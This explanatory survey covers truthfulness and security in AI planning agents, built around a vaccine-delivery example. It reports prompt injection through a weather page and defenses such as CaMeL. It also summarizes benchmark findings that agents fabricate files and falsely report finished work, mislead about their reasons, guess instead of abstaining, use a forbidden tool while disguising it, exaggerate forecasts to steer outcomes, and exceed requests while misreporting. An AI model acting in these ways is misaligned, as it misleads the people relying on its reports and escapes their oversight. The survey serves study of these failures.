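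The researchers attribute this to an attack tool's tendency to repeat whatever works. Thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a few, and a model that trains on them learns to resist those few. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so trivial changes could satisfy them. This is the same problem as a planner's search exploiting its evaluator. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier attack tools were designed for a high success rate with few attempts, without variety of technique as a goal in itself.

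The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers that revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

The check before each action also helps keep agents from giving up whenever a text looks suspicious. Agents can learn this habit from ordinary training, and an attacker can then stop a delivery just by adding a suspicious sentence to the weather page. PIPETTE avoided this problem. When there was no attack, its trained model completed 65 percent of tasks, compared with 62 percent before training.

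### Keeping the plan and the data apart

The second family of remedies assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. For the vaccine delivery, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the dispatcher's request. It never sees the weather page or any other outside text. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
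2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from the weather page, the interpreter gives the page to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value of the kind the program asked for.
4. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may see it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter compares these records with the agency's rules. One rule might be that trucks go only to addresses on the agency's own list. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

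A simplified program for the delivery could be:

```
page    = fetch(WEATHER_PAGE)
closing = reader(page, "When does the bridge close today?", Time)
deliver(20, CLINIC_A)
deliver(20, [CLINIC_B, CLINIC_C], cross_before=closing)
email(DISPATCHER, closing)
```

The names in capitals come from the agency's records, and only `closing` comes from the web. If the page contains an instruction to send the truck elsewhere, the reader may well follow it but can return only a time. The instruction never reaches the model that chose the destinations.

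The guarantee comes from the interpreter, so it holds even if hostile text easily fools the reader. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the language model as a black box, so an agency can use CaMeL with a commercial model that the agency can't inspect or retrain. The paper also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits the programs and connections an agent can use. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an agent from emailing patient lists to a stranger, but CaMeL can because it checks what each message contains and where it is going.

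*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies the restricted Python as a weak point. An error can change which steps a Python program runs, and the type of a value may be unknown until the program runs, so it is hard to prove in advance where information will go. If an attacker words the weather page so that the reader returns something that isn't a time, the program stops with an error, and the attacker has cancelled the delivery without giving any instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests a purpose-built language, similar to the research language FlowCaml, which rejects a program before it runs if information could flow to the wrong place.

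*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a later design that applies the same division to monitoring. One model reads the untrusted material and another decides whether the agent is misbehaving. An agency could add such a monitor to an existing planner without rebuilding the planner. But the monitor has to recognise an attack, whereas CaMeL's rules block a forbidden delivery even when no one notices the attack.

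### What the separation costs

CaMeL makes some tasks impossible. If the dispatcher tells it to "do whatever clinic B asks for in its email", the planning model can't write the program, because it can't read the email. Other tasks fail because the program rests on wrong assumptions about material the planning model hasn't read. The program may extract one closing time when the page lists two, and the planning model can't check the page to find the error. These limits have little effect on routine deliveries, whose steps are known in advance, but they would severely restrict an assistant that mostly deals with email.

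The rules also take work to get right, because loose rules let harmful actions through and overly strict ones make the interpreter keep asking the dispatcher for permission. After approving 50 harmless requests, a dispatcher may stop reading them.

The guarantee also depends on the request being trustworthy. If the dispatcher copies a stranger's message into the request, the planning model will read the message as part of its instructions.

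CaMeL's main limitation is that it does not ensure that the values are true. A false closing time passes every check in the example because the program is written to accept a time from the web. Checking the finished plan against a formal description wouldn't help if the description contains the same false time. Training the reader to resist hostile text is therefore still useful, but it can't help when the page's only fault is false information. If a hostile page has the same wording as an honest page would have on a day of floods, any planner that reads only that page must treat the two alike.

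The agency can ask for a second source, but weather sites often copy the same forecast, so calling the bridge operator is a better check than consulting another website.

### When the plan has to change

The hardest case for CaMeL is a plan that should change because of what the planner reads. Suppose a flood may have closed the bridge for two days, and the town runs an emergency ferry only while the bridge is shut. The truck must cross by whichever is available, and the planner can find out which only from the web.

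No planner can satisfy noninterference and also deliver the vaccine both when the bridge is open and when it is shut. Let u be a true report that the bridge is open and u′ a true report that it is shut. Noninterference requires A(t, u) = A(t, u′), so the truck takes the same route in both cases, and in one of them that route is impossible. Better models can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the definition of noninterference.

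The agency can accept a weaker property. Let B(t) be a set of action lists that the planner fixes before it reads anything untrusted. The planner is secure in this weaker sense if A(t, u) always belongs to B(t). In CaMeL, the planning model can write both routes into its program, which then chooses between them based on the reader's answer. A hostile page can then send the truck to a ferry that isn't running, which wastes some hours, but it can't send the truck to a thief. The agency can also check each route beforehand and decide whether it could tolerate the truck taking that route because of a false report.

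This works well when there are few alternatives, but their number grows quickly. Ten roads that may each be open or shut give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for anyone to read through. A classical planner can avoid listing them all. The reader fills in a table with one entry per road, and the planner searches for a route using the agency's own goal, addresses and list of actions. Hostile text can then falsify the table but can't add a destination. It can still mark every road as shut, and the planner will then correctly report that no plan exists and the clinics will get nothing. The agency should therefore let a single web page change the route, but phone someone before cancelling a delivery.

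A table has entries only for possibilities someone foresaw. Suppose the weather page reports that the army has built a temporary bridge at the next village. This could save the delivery, but the table has no entry for a new bridge and the agency's list has no address for it. The planner can use the news only if a model that has read the page is allowed to add a place to the list, and an attacker would need the same permission to redirect the truck.

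Designs that fix the plan early are therefore least useful in emergencies, when plans most often need unforeseen changes. For work that is easy to undo, such as a draft timetable, the agency could let a well-trained model replan freely and accept the small risk of an attack. For the vaccine, the planner should stop and pass the news to the dispatcher, who can call the army before sending the truck to the new bridge.

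## What it means for a plan to be truthful

A plan is a set of instructions, and an instruction such as "cross the bridge before 10" can be unwise or impossible, but not true or false. Still, giving a dispatcher a plan implies the claim that it should work, because the dispatcher will assume so.

The implied claim is that if someone takes these steps from the present situation, they will reach the goal with at least a certain probability, and without serious side effects that the planner hasn't mentioned. In symbols, the part about the goal is

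P(goal reached | a₁, …, a_T taken from s₀) ≥ p.

If the planner doesn't state a plan's probability of success, the context determines what probability is implied. A dispatcher who asks for a vaccine delivery plan and gets one without comment will expect it to work nearly every time. If the plan's real chance of success is 60 percent, that implied claim is false, while an explicit claim of 60 percent would be true, whether or not the vaccine arrives that day.

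Such a claim can be false even when the plan is valid, because the description of the task may be wrong.

The implied claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Kind of claim | Example from the vaccine plan | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The depot has 40 boxes | It has 38 |
| Effect of an action | Unloading 20 boxes at clinic A empties the truck | Two boxes from an earlier trip are still inside |
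| Forecast | The truck has an 80 percent chance of crossing before 10 | Its real chance is 50 percent |
| Cost | The trips will use 90 litres of fuel | The estimate omits the drive back to the depot |
| Reason | The planner chose a day crossing because the night road is icy | It would have chosen the same crossing in summer |
| Later report | All 40 boxes have arrived | Eight are still in the truck |

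Staff can count the boxes before the truck leaves, but they need a long record of forecasts to tell whether the planner's "80 percent" forecasts can be trusted. The outcome of a delivery doesn't show why the planner chose the route.

### Five properties that can come apart

A planner's statements can be good or bad in at least five ways:

- It is truthful if it asserts only what is true, with confidence that fits the evidence.
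- It is honest if it asserts only what it believes.
- It is calibrated if events to which it gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.
- It is non-deceptive if it doesn't lead people to false beliefs, even by means of true statements.
- It reports its reasons faithfully if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its choice.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, express the first two as logical implications and add a third property, being "undeluded". For every statement S,

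Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A planner that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. An honest planner with an out-of-date timetable sincerely gives the wrong closing time, so it is not truthful. A dishonest system can also make a true statement. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

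Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty. If 80 percent of the agency's deliveries arrive on time, a planner that gives every delivery an 80 percent chance of arriving on time is perfectly calibrated. It would give that same estimate even when its own data showed that the bridge was shut.

A planner can mislead even if everything it says is literally true. For example, it could say "No truck has ever been late to clinic C" when no truck has ever gone there. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) and other works call this paltering.

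Reporting reasons faithfully is separate from describing the world accurately. Suppose a planner reports that it chose a day crossing because the night road is icy. The road is icy, but the planner's evaluator counts only distance, so ice played no part in the choice. The dispatcher will then wrongly expect the planner to change its plan when the ice melts. To test the stated reason, the agency can remove the ice from the task description and see whether the choice changes. A planner can also report its reasons faithfully and be wrong about the world, for example if it chose a bridge that it incorrectly represented as open and gave that as its reason.

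### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule can reward a planner for stating its real beliefs about the future. The usual one is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If the planner assigns probability f to an event, its score is (f − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the planner believes the truck has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. The table shows its expected score for each forecast it could give, and what that score would be if the agency used the plain distance between f and y instead.

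| Forecast | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the best expected Brier score. With plain distance, the planner would do best by claiming certainty. The general reason is that if the planner believes the probability is p, its expected Brier score is

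p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The planner's forecast f doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f = p, so no forecast does better on average than the honest one. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

The Brier score also rewards more informative predictions. The planner that gives 80 percent for every delivery averages 0.16, while one that always predicted correctly which deliveries would be late could score 0. But the incentive to report honest probabilities disappears if the agency also rewards confidence. For example, if dispatchers tend to approve plans with high stated probabilities, and the planner's training rewards approval, the planner has an incentive to exaggerate those probabilities.

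### A standard that needs no theory of belief

Honesty is hard to enforce because it is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A judge would consider what information the system had and what AI systems of the time could understand, but not why the system made the statement.

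Suppose the bridge operator moves the closing time from 10 to 9, but the planner states that the bridge closes at 10. If the planner has only the old timetable and no way to learn of the change, its statement is false but not negligent. If the planner has read a page that gives the new time, the statement is negligent, whether the planner misread the page or gave the old time to get its plan approved.

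Evans and colleagues also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would be easy to evade. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Training could produce what they call "strategic delusion", in which a system that is rewarded for stating a falsehood but must also pass honesty checks comes to believe the falsehood. And in a system with many parts, the part that writes the report may sincerely repeat another part's error, much as a company's spokesperson may repeat something her colleagues know is false. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built the planner could be responsible for what the whole system says.

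*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues that making language models truthful would also be good practice for the harder problem of getting AI systems with general human-level abilities to pursue what people want. Hilton reasons that a negligent falsehood is a clear, small example of the larger failure, because the model could have done what people wanted but didn't. Rare failures matter in both problems, and simply rewarding answers that people approve of probably won't solve either.

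Hilton's provisional target was that 99.9 percent of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90 percent of AI researchers should be unable to elicit one within ten messages. The first figure is less strict than it looks for a planner, because rare errors add up when a plan depends on 84 unhedged claims.

Hilton accepted that this research might lose sight of the core problem, and that more truthful models would be more profitable and so might speed up AI development. He thought the case for it was strongest if AI was 10 to 40 years from transforming society. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles every few months, so there may be much less time to practise. But the argument for truthful planners doesn't depend on Hilton's, because a false closing time can ruin a delivery however far off transformative AI is.

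### Contested claims and caveats

A truthfulness standard needs judges to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda. For questions that the judges can't settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, they suggest penalising only overconfident statements. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

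This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people also disagree about which questions are open. Someone who thinks a claim is plainly false may see a caveat as an excuse to include it. The judges would also have to decide how literally to take a statement. "There is no traffic at night" is false if one car passes, but few drivers would object to it.

The problem is smaller for planners than for systems that discuss politics, because people can check many of a planner's claims against what happens. By hour 48, everyone can find out whether the boxes arrived. Disputes will mostly be about words such as "safe" or "fair", as in the claim that it is fair to serve the largest clinic first.

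A planner could also use caveats to avoid saying anything that people could hold against it. *Machine Bullshit* lists vague qualifiers of this kind as "weasel words". Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that don't qualify their answers too heavily, but that preference may not help when the planner's vendor wants to avoid blame and the agency has few other planners to choose from.

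Requiring a planner to state probabilities is a better safeguard than accepting vague warnings. "Delays are possible" fits any outcome, but an agency can score "an 80 percent chance of arriving on time" against actual arrivals. A number alone can still make an estimate seem more certain than it is, so the planner should also state the basis for its estimate. An 80 percent estimate based on 500 similar trips deserves more trust than one based on a guess.

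### Getting a planner to report what it knows

Judges of truthfulness can only penalise falsehoods they can recognise. A planner may have information that the judges can't check, and getting it to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a planner that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, though the people watching see only a diamond.

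They suggest adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases in which they are sure of the answer. The training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

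If the people never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score. Otherwise, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

The health agency could face the same problem. Suppose the truck's thermometer is next to the cooling vent. On a hot day, boxes near the doors get too warm while the thermometer reads 4 degrees, and the planner's world model can predict both. If the dispatcher asks whether the vaccine will stay cold, a direct translator would answer no, but a human simulator would answer yes because the dispatcher would conclude that from the thermometer. The human simulator would also answer yes if asked whether it was being honest, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates.

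One remedy is to have a person devise a trick that would fool other people, and then label the example correctly. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick a human could invent. It would still miss tricks that no human would think of. Another remedy is to reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

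*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument as theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the process may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. These theorems also apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

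The second theorem shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed. It assumes that training selects systems by their behaviour alone and doesn't favour any of those that perform equally well. Real training may favour some of them, depending largely on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation would be easier, because the predictor already represents what is happening. But simulating the person may be easier if the predictor's model of the world is far more complicated than the person's.

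Researchers have begun to measure whether models report what they believe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, asks it to act on the same information. If the action and the stated probability together predict the truth better than the stated probability alone, the model had information that it didn't report. A planner would fail this test if it always gave a bridge a 95 percent chance of being open but routed trucks around it on exactly the days it was shut.

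In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's belief from many of its responses. A single stated probability captured over 90 percent of that belief's predictive value in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Such results make honesty easier to measure than it seemed in 2021, but they don't show that a model will be honest when its evaluators can't tell what is true.

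*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use what the model knows about evaluators. It trains the model with evaluators of varying quality, stating the quality each time, and later asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate and may only learn to simulate a somewhat better human.

A simpler option for the thermometer is for the agency to put a sensor in every box on some trips and use the readings to train the reporter. A reporter that simulates a dispatcher would then lose points whenever the boxes near the doors got warm. This fixes the one blind spot the agency has thought of.

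### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts become false because people believe them. Suppose the planner publishes the probability of a traffic jam on the bridge. If the figure is above 50 percent, drivers take another road and there is no jam. Otherwise, they all use the bridge and cause one. Any probability the planner publishes will therefore be wrong.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, if the forecaster makes it conditional on what they do. For example, "If drivers use the bridge there will be a jam, and if they avoid it there won't" stays true whatever drivers decide. A plan already implies a conditional forecast of what will happen if someone takes certain steps.

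This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the steps in the condition. If staff at clinic C hear that the delivery is certain to arrive by 6, they may leave the door locked until then, and a truck that comes at 5 can't unload. The truck has taken every step in the plan, but the forecast has changed the outcome by changing what the staff did.

In other cases, several forecasts would be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it publishes probability p, the real probability becomes

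f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest, because making any one of them causes the real probability to match it. But a forecast of 100 percent raises the real probability to 94.6 percent and has an expected Brier score of 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 of the best honest forecasts. The AI would therefore score best by exaggerating, which would help cause the run on the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world.

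Conditional forecasts don't remove this incentive, because the agency can score only the forecast for the plan it carries out. Suppose the planner estimates that the bridge route has a 70 percent chance of success and the ferry route 5 percent. If it reports these estimates, the agency picks the bridge and the planner's expected Brier score is 0.21. If it reports 1 percent for the bridge and 5 percent for the ferry, the agency picks the ferry and the expected score is 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the planner does better by steering the agency towards a failure that is easy to predict.

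Boeken and colleagues show that combining a proper score with the agency's own benefit can solve this problem. For example, the agency could give the planner one point for a successful delivery and subtract its Brier score. An honest planner would expect 0.49 points from the bridge route, and the trick would earn it almost nothing.

### Leaving out a better plan

Suppose the planner returns a plan and correctly estimates its chance of success at 90 percent. Everything in the output is true, but it leaves out that a neighbouring agency would lend a second truck for free, which would raise the chance to 99 percent.

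Under the standard Evans and colleagues propose, the planner has done nothing wrong, because a system almost never has to volunteer information. They also describe a broader kind of truthfulness that includes being informative and not misleading people, but they consider it too vague to enforce.

Whether the omission is deceptive depends on the request. If the dispatcher asked for the best plan, returning this one implies that the planner has no better one, which is false. If the dispatcher asked only for a plan that works, returning this one doesn't imply that, though most people would still expect a good adviser to mention the truck.

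The dispatcher can guard against this kind of omission by asking about it directly. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification" and suggest, for example, asking the system whether a day's independent research would significantly change the user's mind. With every request, the agency could ask the planner whether it considered any plan with a higher chance of success and, if so, why it rejected that plan. A planner that knows about the second truck would then have to mention it, refuse to answer or lie.

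If a planner's search never found the option of borrowing a truck, asking whether it considered a better plan doesn't help, because it can truthfully answer no. The failure is in the search, so demanding more truthful answers won't fix it.

### A planner can be robust or truthful without being both

A planner can produce robust plans and still make false claims about them. Suppose its deliveries arrive on time however the dispatcher words the request, however long the planner searches and whatever hostile text it reads, but it always reports half the trip's true cost to the agency. Tests that reword the request would not expose this error.

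A planner might report accurately when clinics have familiar names but invent arrival times when the database calls them LOC-0047 and LOC-0048. It would look truthful in a test on last year's deliveries if those used the familiar names. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues gives a reason to expect such cases, since even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee honesty on new inputs.

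A planner could also be truthful under every wording without being robust. If it can't plan for a clinic called LOC-0047 and reports the failure, the agency gets no delivery plan but isn't misled.

Evans treats robust truthfulness as a goal in its own right: a system should stay truthful on any sensible input, including input from people trying to make it say something false. To test for this, the agency has to change the request, then check whether the planner's statements are true as well as whether its plan works. For example, after renaming the clinics, the agency should compare the planner's stated costs and arrival times with the actual ones.

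## How truthful planning agents are, and how they are trained to be

When a tool breaks partway through a task, many AI agents report success anyway. For example, a planner might report that it delivered 40 boxes when eight of them are still in the truck. Agents also give misleading reasons for their choices and guess at facts they don't know. Developers have begun to train models to avoid these faults, with large gains on some tests and almost none on others.

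### False reports of finished work

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks that the models could not complete as asked. The researchers had broken or removed a tool, supplied the wrong file, or requested a file that didn't exist. Nobody told the models to lie. A run counted as deceptive if the final report hid both the failure and the real source of the answer. A model that made up a file but labelled it as a placeholder counted as honest.

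| What went wrong | What counted as deceptive | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without mentioning it | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answering without mentioning it | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There was no download tool | Hiding the failed download | 72.1% | 72.5% |
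| The file to download didn't exist | Hiding the failed download | 60.7% | 0% |

When the file didn't exist, the agents made one up, saved it and passed it off as the real one in 45 percent of runs on average. The logs often show that the agent had noticed the problem. One agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then chose a number and gave a plausible explanation for it.

The form of the request strongly affected how often the models hid failures. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2. Telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rate, from 77.5 to 30 percent for GLM-4.5. If the agency's planner must fill in a form with a box for "number delivered",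 the agency should add a box for what went wrong.

### Telling deception from error

A planner can make a false report because it miscounted the boxes, in which case it needs to count better rather than be more honest. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to distinguish such mistakes from dishonesty.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the relevant facts. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent then claims to have downloaded it, for example, the run counts as deceptive. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a reward for finishing or a hint that nobody will check. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed with a panel of human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

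*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tracks when the agent learned each fact. If the agent runs code on turn 5, the result counts as known only from turn 6. The 477 tasks use simulated email, shopping and payment services, with pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice that threatens the agent's future use. The paper does not count an honestly reported failure as deceptive, or a misleading claim that the agent later corrects.

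Two models took both tests, with very different results:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDecept, with pressure | 0% | 15.0% |
| DecepEval, using tools, neutral | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| DecepEval, using tools, with inducement | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| DecepEval, coding, neutral | 20.4% | 1.6% |
| DecepEval, coding, with inducement | 64.4% | 31.7% |
| DecepEval, long tasks, neutral | 58.3% | 1.5% |
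| DecepEval, long tasks, with inducement | 83.3% | 47.8% |

Claude Opus 5 looks perfectly honest on AgentDecept but deceptive in most of DecepEval's long tasks. Favouritism by the judge models doesn't explain the gap, because DecepEval's judge, Claude Fable 5, was harsh on Claude models, and AgentDecept's judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave Gemini models the two highest deception rates. The tests' definitions of deception probably matter more. DecepEval counts exploiting a software test as deception, and in long tasks it may count overlooking an update as hiding it. Neither test measures a model's general honesty, so the agency should test its planner on deliveries.

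The benchmarks do all show that deception depends heavily on circumstances. In DecepEval, inducements raised every model's rate of deception, to an average of 87 percent in long tasks and 37 percent in coding. Xu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because a program can quickly expose a false claim about code. Medicine and the life sciences had one of the highest rates, 74 percent with inducements.

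In AgentDecept, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception under pressure, at 25 percent. In one run it used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, deceived in 1.7 percent of the runs that the judge could decide, much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, from July.

The next version seems to have been worse. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026), but tests found that the model could go further than users had asked and then misreport its own actions (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). An upgrade can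 therefore make a planner less honest, so the agency should repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

### Misleading reasons

Agents can also mislead people about why they chose a plan. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents assign staff to two projects. Bob must work on the first, and either Alice or Carol must join him. Both women have told colleagues in private that they refuse to work with Bob because he harassed them. Their agents have read these messages and have been told to keep them confidential, but another agent keeps asking for concrete reasons.

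An agent in this position can mislead, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in and accept the project with Bob. Of 140 agents based on open models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among these, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the second project when she had written that she wasn't. Another 66 made no specific false claim but misleadingly presented a true consideration as their real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, and most of them declined to explain. Checking each statement against the facts would therefore miss 66 of the 107 misleading agents.

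Instructions to keep information confidential made agents less honest. With no such instruction, 71 percent of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38 percent did not deceive anyone. Under the strictest instruction, those shares fell to 1 percent and 21 percent. The plans were also worse, with only 16 of 70 runs at the middle level of confidentiality ending with both projects properly staffed.

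The researchers designed this scenario to create a conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. Even a small change to the scenario altered how the models compared. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, but when a colleague's movable appointment could serve as an excuse, it presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs.

The health agency could create a similar conflict by telling its planner to keep drivers' medical details private and then asking why a particular driver isn't on the route. It would do better to accept "for a confidential reason" as an answer, because demanding a fuller explanation gives the planner an incentive to make one up.

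### Guessing

Planners also state guesses as facts. To measure this, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

When the firm launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model guessed less often and was no less accurate, but it still guessed at about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

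A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. The lowest in Artificial Analysis's September ranking was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that could get this rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The number of wrong answers also depends on accuracy. A planner that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. One that answers 40 percent correctly and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest gives 6, and the dispatcher has to look up the other 54.

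### Why training produces falsehoods

Some falsehoods begin when a model first learns from text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. They expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. A clinic's opening hours are similar.

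Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

This explains guessing better than it explains false reports of finished work, where the agent has usually just read an error message. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches because ignoring them carries no clear penalty. In one example from AgentDecept, two agents had to forward a return label by email, but the attachment was unreadable. One reported the problem. The other wrote a fake label, sent it under the original filename,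 reported success and received the higher score for completing the task.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe the general problem with a result from earlier work. Let J(π) be the true average value of an agent π, and J_obs(π) the value that an evaluator assigns after seeing only part of what it did. Suppose π* is truly the best agent, but training picks a worse one, π′, because it has the highest J_obs. Then

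[J_obs(π′) − J(π′)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π′).

Training selects the worse agent only if the evaluator overrates it by enough to make up for its worse performance. Suppose planners are scored on the share of deliveries they report as successful. An honest planner that completes 80 percent of its deliveries scores 80 percent. Another completes 70 percent but reports half of its failures as successes, so it scores 85 percent. By training on these scores, developers would select the dishonest planner without intending to.

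The same researchers saw this happen in three small models. The models had to answer questions by searching the web, but they also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. They used the tool on less than 1 percent of questions before training, and on more than 99 percent after training that rewarded only correct answers. They also presented the tool's answers as ordinary search results on 5 to 15 percent of questions.

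### Making it worthwhile to abstain

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scores so that guessing doesn't pay. A test would state a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

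points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score on an ordinary test | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

AA-Omniscience's main index takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent confident. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly and scored 43, which implies that it got about 24 percent wrong. With a 3-point penalty, the same answers would score 67 − 72 = −5, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Fable 5.1 might well answer fewer questions if the test stated the larger penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold.

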